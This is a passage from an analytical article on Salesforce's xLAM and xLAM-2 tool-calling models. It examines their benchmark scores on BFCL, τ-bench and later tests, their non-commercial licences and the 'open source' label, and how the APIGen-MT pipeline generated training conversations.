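In the unified format, the 8x22B model solved 44 tasks, while GPT-4 fell to 34 and GPT-4o to 22. Zhang and colleagues attribute xLAM's steadier results to its training on that format. This is an advantage for developers who adopt the format, but it means the test is not a neutral comparison. The smaller xLAM models still did worse in the unified format despite this training. The 8x7B version dropped from 41 tasks to 32, about the same proportion as GPT-4.

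In the published figures for this test, two xLAM models have a higher overall success rate than they do in any of the three subjects, which is impossible if both figures measure the same thing. Averaging the subject scores still puts the 8x22B model first, with 0.58 against 0.42 for GPT-4.

The comparison on ToolBench is less reliable. The AgentOhana team had tested all its models in the same period, because live services go down and change. The September paper's scores for GPT-4 and three other models are identical to AgentOhana's, which suggests that the xLAM team compared new runs with old results. Two column headings are also swapped between the papers. On unfamiliar tools from familiar categories, xLAM-7b-r scored 0.530 and GPT-4 scored either 0.505 or 0.545, depending on which paper has the headings right.

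### Gains from varying and cleaning the data

To test whether the data processing helped, Zhang's team trained 7B models on three versions of the data: raw, varied, and varied with the errors removed. Varying the data raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points on ToolBench, 5.8 on Webshop and 18.3 on ToolQuery. Removing the errors added another 23.4 points on ToolQuery. ToolQuery has 60 tasks, so its two gains amount to about 11 and 14 tasks, which is too many to attribute to chance.

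A later test at the same lab showed that training on raw data could make a model worse. In *ActionStudio*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mixtral 8x22B on raw and on processed data, then tested both versions on Salesforce's private benchmark of CRM tasks. Accuracy on function calls was 65% before fine-tuning, 44% after training on the raw data and 75% after training on the processed data. Automatic filtering still has limits, since the ratings from the team's judging models matched human ratings only about 70% of the time, even after the team had tuned the models to match them.

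### Licences and the phrase "open source"

Anyone can download the xLAM models, but Salesforce restricts what people may do with them.

| Release | Terms |
|---|---|
| xLAM-1b-fc-r and xLAM-7b-fc-r | CC BY-NC 4.0, plus DeepSeek's licence |
| The three general models of September 2024 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| xLAM-2 models | Research only, plus Meta's licence for those built on Llama |
| xlam-function-calling-60k dataset | CC BY 4.0 |

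The non-profit Creative Commons wrote both CC licences as standard terms for sharing work. CC BY lets people copy, adapt and sell a work if they credit its makers. CC BY-NC excludes uses mainly intended for commercial advantage or payment. A start-up could therefore train a commercial model on the 60,000 APIGen examples, which Liu and colleagues released under CC BY, but it would need separate permission to put xLAM-1B, which is under CC BY-NC, in a paid app.

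In August 2026, Salesforce still limited the xLAM-2 release to research purposes. Users of the 8B and 70B models must also follow Meta's Llama terms. Those terms allow most commercial uses but do not lift Salesforce's restriction. They also require the names of derived models to begin with "Llama", which explains names such as Llama-xLAM-2-70b-fc-r.

In its September 2024 announcement, Salesforce called the models "non-commercial, open-source". These terms contradict each other under the standard definition of open source, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, which does not allow licences to exclude a field of use such as business. "Open weights" is the accurate term for xLAM.

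The distinction matters because Salesforce aimed the announcement partly at companies. It described the 8x7B model as ideal for industrial applications, and an analyst it quoted said the small model made high-performance AI accessible to more companies. SiliconANGLE reported an "open-source release" for developers and enterprise users to experiment with. The licence may allow experimenting, but it generally doesn't allow running a commercial service. Salesforce has used a true open-source licence elsewhere. The European Open Source AI Index lists the base model of CodeGen, Salesforce's earlier model for writing code, under Apache 2.0.

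The instruction data didn't require Salesforce to restrict xLAM either, because Zhang's team had removed datasets with non-commercial licences from that part of the training set. A likelier reason is that Salesforce planned to offer an enhanced version "exclusively to customers", as it promised on the page for the 8x7B model.

The index's criteria also include open licences for a project's data and training code, and xLAM falls short here too. Salesforce has published the APIGen examples but not the complete training mixture. In *ActionStudio*, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the lab had not fully released xLAM's code or the software that converted its data. They published a new training framework and a selection of ready-to-use datasets. Salesforce released 5,000 trajectories for xLAM-2, but *APIGen-MT* shows that the models were also trained on other data. *APIGen-MT* describes the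 trajectories as open-sourced, but Salesforce has used that term so loosely for the models that it doesn't establish whether commercial use is allowed.

### The proprietary version and Agentforce

Salesforce announced the xLAM family together with xGen-Sales, a proprietary commercial model meant for Agentforce, the company's platform for building AI agents that deal with customers. Its uses included summarising sales calls, adding details to contact lists and tracking possible deals. Salesforce said xGen-Sales had finished a pilot and had outperformed much larger models in the company's own evaluations, but the announcement contains no scores to support this.

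The relation between xLAM and Agentforce is less clear. In September 2024 Salesforce wrote that "a significantly more advanced, proprietary version is powering Agentforce". About eight months later, in its post on xLAM-2, it called the work "currently a research effort" and said it was still building stronger xLAM models for its products. That post appeared between 30 April 2025, the date of a leaderboard it includes, and 14 May, when Mexico Business News quoted it in *Salesforce Expands xLAM Portfolio, Enhances AI Agent Capabilities* (2025).

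Both statements could be true, but Salesforce's wording does not make clear how. The 2025 remark may apply only to the new generation, while an improved version of the first was already in use. Or the 2024 announcement may have used "version" loosely, for another model with similar training. The 8x7B model's page adds to the doubt, because Salesforce said there that the enhanced version was still to come "soon".

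The benchmark results in this section are for the research models. They do not measure how well Agentforce works, and problems in the research models do not necessarily affect the product. The closest public evidence is the CRM benchmark in *ActionStudio*, on which an experimental xLAM based on Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87%, compared with 84% for the unmodified Llama model and 86% for DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. Fine-tuning raised the Llama model's accuracy on function calls from 72% to 79%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached 83% without Salesforce's training.

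## APIGen-MT and xLAM-2, the 2025 extension to conversations

According to Salesforce's 2025 post, the first xLAM models depended on a customer's request containing everything needed to carry it out. The request to cancel Jane Doe's order leaves out the order number, and APIGen's single-turn examples did not teach a model to ask for it. Other customers say only that they need help with a refund, or that they tried to cancel and it didn't work. The agent often has to find the missing detail in the company's order system.

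Conversations of this kind are hard to generate in one pass. Each turn depends on the results of earlier calls, so one invented result can spoil everything after it. If a model got each step right 95% of the time, only 54% of its 12-step conversations would be free of errors. *APIGen-MT*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, therefore determines the correct actions first and then generates the dialogue.

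### Drafting and checking a task

The team built its data around τ-bench (tau-bench), a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline under written company rules. The test comes with the rules, databases and 28 functions, of which 15 only read data and 13 change it.

The pipeline maps which functions can use the results of others and picks plausible sequences from that map. It adds a selection of company rules, some database records, a description of the customer's personality and a few example tasks. From this material a language model drafts what the team calls a blueprint. A simplified one for Jane Doe might look like this:

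```json
{
  "instruction": "You are Jane Doe. Cancel your kettle order, which you no longer need, and find out how much you will get back.",
  "actions": [
    {"name": "cancel_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "W1042", "reason": "no longer needed"}}
  ],
  "outputs": ["39.50"]
}
```

Software checks the format and runs the actions in the simulated shop, much as the 2024 pipeline did with single calls. It also records what changed in the database, here one order going from "pending" to "cancelled". The 2025 pipeline adds a check of the company rules, which the team turned into small test programs. If the shop forbids cancelling dispatched orders and the kettle has already shipped, the blueprint fails. The programs examine the whole sequence of actions, because an action that is fine by itself can break a rule when it follows another.

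A panel of language models then reviews the blueprint and decides by majority vote. Each model gives a 0 or 1 for whether the actions match the instruction, whether the task is complete, whether the expected outputs answer the customer's questions, and whether the scenario is plausible and not trivial. The panel could catch, for example, a blueprint that cancels a second order Jane never mentioned. *APIGen-MT* describes the judges as diverse, but they may be less independent than that suggests, because the paper names only GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which the team also used to write the tasks and simulate the conversations.

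When a blueprint fails, a model summarises the reasons and the writing model tries again, up to three times for retail tasks and five for airline tasks. With this feedback, 70% of tasks passed, compared with 28% without it. These percentages don't measure how many of the accepted tasks are correct, and repeated revision gives the writing model several chances to satisfy the same judges.

To make harder tasks, the pipeline combines simple ones that have already passed and involve the same customer. It joins their actions into one sequence and rechecks the company rules, since one task might cancel an order that another returns. A model then writes a single instruction covering all the actions, and the panel reviews the result. This is easier than drafting a long task from scratch, where a mistake in any step means starting over.

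### Acting out the conversation

In the second phase, a language model plays Jane Doe. It has the instruction and her personality but no information about the functions, and it is prompted to reveal only what the current step needs. GPT-4o plays the agent. Jane might begin by saying she wants to cancel an order. The agent asks who she is, looks up her orders, learns that she means the kettle, cancels that order and tells her the refund amount.

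Software compares the final database with the one the blueprint's actions would have produced, and checks the agent's answers against the expected outputs. The agent can look things up in any order, since only the outcome counts. It gets up to three attempts at each task, and the pipeline keeps every distinct conversation that succeeds.

These simulations succeeded 67% of the time. If that figure is per task, about 47 of every 100 proposed tasks led to a usable conversation. The conversations contain an average of seven function calls and six customer messages, and the longest has 29 turns.

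Keeping only successful conversations removes the tasks that GPT-4o can't complete, so the training data contains little of the hardest work. The team suggested using the failures as negative examples in future. The check on the final state also can't detect mistakes that don't affect the database. An agent that cancels Jane's order without asking her to confirm reaches the same state as one that asks, even though Savarese wanted this kind of approval before critical actions.

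Salesforce released 5,000 conversations as the dataset APIGen-MT-5k and fine-tuned five models, the xLAM-2 family. The 8B and 70B models start from Meta's Llama 3.1, and the 1B, 3B and 32B models start from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each model learned to reproduce every agent response from the conversation before it.

The training mix also included the 2024 APIGen examples and other agent data, some of it from *ActionStudio*, the lab's framework for preparing such data and training on it. The team trained the models with LLaMA-Factory, an open-source library. It did not report results for a model trained without the new conversations, so the benchmark scores reflect the whole mix.

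### First place on BFCL V3

On 3 April 2025, the two largest xLAM-2 models led the third version of BFCL, which added multi-turn tasks. The table gives scores in per cent. "Live" calls come from real users' requests, and the last column shows how often a model correctly made no call when no function was suitable.

| Rank | Model | Overall | Multi-turn | Live single-turn | No suitable function |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
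| 1 | xLAM-2-70B | 78.19 | 75.12 | 72.63 | 78.74 |
| 2 | xLAM-2-32B | 75.83 | 66.38 | 73.79 | 76.25 |
| 4 | xLAM-2-8B | 72.83 | 69.25 | 66.73 | 64.11 |
| 5 | GPT-4o (prompted) | 72.08 | 47.62 | 79.83 | 83.76 |
| 7 | GPT-4o (function-calling mode) | 69.58 | 41.00 | 79.65 | 83.15 |
| 11 | o1 (prompted) | 67.87 | 36.00 | 80.63 | 87.78 |
| 14 | xLAM-2-3B | 65.11 | 56.00 | 58.69 | 57.94 |
| 36 | xLAM-2-1B | 58.90 | 43.12 | 59.88 | 56.87 |

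The 70B model's lead comes from multi-turn tasks, where it beat the better GPT-4o entry by 27.5 points, far too much for chance. Even the 1B model outscored o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on these tasks. GPT-4o led the 70B model by seven points on live single-turn calls, so a company whose customers mostly make simple, complete requests would have had little reason to prefer xLAM-2 for its accuracy.

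The small models also too often called a function when none was suitable. The 3B model did so in 42% of such cases. *APIGen-MT* highlights that model's 94.44% on relevance detection, but this score covers only requests that a function could serve. It probably means 17 correct answers out of 18, since all the scores in that category are multiples of one eighteenth.

### τ-bench and repeated trials

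τ-bench scores an agent on the same things as the pipeline's second phase, the final database and the information the customer receives. Its overall score is the plain average of the retail and airline scores. The figures below are success rates in per cent. The Salesforce team took the scores for o1 and Claude from Anthropic's publications.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
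| o1 | 73.5 | 54.2 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 71.5 | 48.8 | 60.1 |
| xLAM-2-70B | 67.1 | 45.2 | 56.2 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 64.3 | 45.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 62.8 | 43.0 | 52.9 |
| xLAM-2-8B | 58.2 | 35.2 | 46.7 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 44.4 | 32.0 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.4 | 26.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 24.4 | 25.0 | 24.7 |
| xLAM-2-1B | 22.5 | 21.0 | 21.8 |

Fine-tuning added 18 points to the 70B Llama model and 30 to the 32B Qwen model. The 3B model matched an unmodified Llama model more than 20 times its size.

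The lead over GPT-4o is much less secure. When the team repeated the retail test with a more reliable simulated customer, which used the best of four candidate replies for each message, GPT-4o rose to 67.0% and xLAM-2-70B to 68.8%. The gap shrank from 4.3 points to 1.8, or about two tasks out of 115. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that changing the simulated customer shifts scores by up to 23.7 points. Scores also depend on the prompt. An optimised prompt raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall τ-bench score from 59.8% to 69.8%.

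A business also needs to know whether an agent that succeeds today will succeed on the same task tomorrow. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of k independent trials, averaged over N tasks:

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N

Here p₁ is the agent's chance of completing the first task in a single trial, and so on. Two agents with the same ordinary success rate of 60% can have different pass^5 scores. If one always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, its pass^5 is still 60%. If the other has a 60% chance on every task, its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

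xLAM-2-70B's scores fell less than its rivals' as k increased. On airline tasks it had a higher pass^5 than Claude despite a slightly lower score on single trials. The airline test has only 50 tasks, so a few of them could decide such a comparison. Claude did better on the longest tasks and needed fewer exchanges with the customer, because xLAM-2-70B tended to ask for details in stages.

### Training on the test's own functions

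The main problem with the τ-bench results is that xLAM-2 was trained on the same retail and airline settings that the benchmark tests. The pipeline generated new tasks, but it built them from τ-bench's own functions, company rules and databases. GPT-4o and Claude had no comparable training from Salesforce. xLAM-2's scores therefore measure how well a model performs after training for a particular business, not how well it would serve a bank or a hospital whose rules weren't in its training data.

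This may be the more useful result for a company that wants an agent for its own systems, because it could run the same pipeline on its own functions and rules. It would first need programs that test its rules and a safe copy of its systems in which to run thousands of trial cancellations. Familiarity may also explain some of xLAM-2's consistency. *MAVEN* (2026) raises the broader objection that τ-bench covers too few domains to show much about transfer for any model.

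The BFCL results address part of this concern. The benchmark's multi-turn tasks have their own functions, including ones for managing files, so the 70B model's 75% is good evidence that it can handle sequences of calls outside τ-bench. But the user's messages in BFCL are fixed in advance, so the test can't show how an agent deals with someone who responds to its questions. It also doesn't test whether an agent follows a company's rules. Because the model was trained on a mix of data, its BFCL result can't show how much the APIGen-MT conversations contributed.

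A later independent test comes closer to the Jane Doe problem. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on 256 conversations of four tasks each, modelled on patterns in real user logs. The users in them leave out details they mentioned earlier, combine several requests or drift into chat. People checked the correct calls by hand.

| Share of tasks correct | xLAM-2-70B | GPT-4o |
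|---|---:|---:|
| One call needed | 64.45% | 60.16% |
| Several calls needed | 36.72% | 41.80% |
| Clarifying question needed | 28.91% | 39.45% |
| No function needed | 64.84% | 78.13% |
| All tasks | 48.73% | 54.88% |

xLAM-2-70B did well when the right response was a single call, but it asked for clarification in fewer than a third of the cases that required it. That is a poor result for a model meant to ask Jane which order she wants to cancel. Yu and colleagues also found that more than 30% of its errors involved choosing the wrong function, and suggested that specialisation can make models brittle.

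xLAM-2-70B got all four tasks right in only 7.81% of conversations, against 11.72% for GPT-4o. The gap is ten conversations, which could be chance. No model reached 15%, and GPT-5 scored only 5.86%, so the test is harsh and doesn't simply rank models by general ability. The scores for individual tasks are more informative.

### xLAM-2's standing in 2026

Other tests of the smaller models gave mixed results. *TinyLLM* (2025) reports 55.62% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks for the 3B model, close to Salesforce's 56.00%, but only 8.38% for the 1B model, where Salesforce reported 43.12%. A gap that wide probably comes from a difference in set-up or model version, but it makes the 1B result hard to rely on.

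The first-place BFCL ranking is out of date because V4 has replaced V3. *FunReason-MT Technical Report* (2025) gives xLAM-2-3B a score of 7.42% on V4's web-search and memory tasks, and only 1.5% on web search. Salesforce had not designed the models for these tasks, and a partial result for one small model doesn't establish how the family ranks on V4. In *From Failure to Mastery* (2026), training on harder examples of tool use raised an 8B model's score on the same kinds of task from 6.88% to 20.42%.

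General models have become much better at customer service. In *XYEval* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 completed 84% to 90% of the airline tasks in τ²-bench and 85% to 90% of the retail tasks. xLAM-2-70B completed 45% of the airline tasks and 67% of the retail tasks in the original τ-bench. The scores are not directly comparable, but the change of version alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points on airline tasks.

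A high score on τ²-bench doesn't mean an agent is dependable. The same three models completed only 44% to 64% of the airline tasks when those tasks included misleading suggestions. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that models with near-maximum scores on τ²-bench did worse on newly generated, harder tasks. On the banking tasks of τ³-bench, a newer version of the benchmark, the six scores in *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) range from 39% to 55%.

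xLAM-2 appears to be the last generation released under the xLAM name. Research on training action models continued: *LAM SIMULATOR* (2025) describes a way to create data by letting models explore tasks and giving them feedback, and its experiments used the 2024 xLAM models. The closest thing to a successor is Koa, the CRM model that Salesforce introduced in September 2026. Wheatley reports that its training combined fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. The APIGen-MT team had named reinforcement learning as a next step. It is unclear whether Koa came out of the company's earlier work on stronger xLAM models for its own products.

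Koa runs inside Agentforce on Salesforce's own systems. Outside developers can download *SOV-Omni-1-Mini*, a 31-billion-parameter voice model with function calling from Salesforce Sovereign Intelligence. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, which xLAM-2's research-only terms do not.
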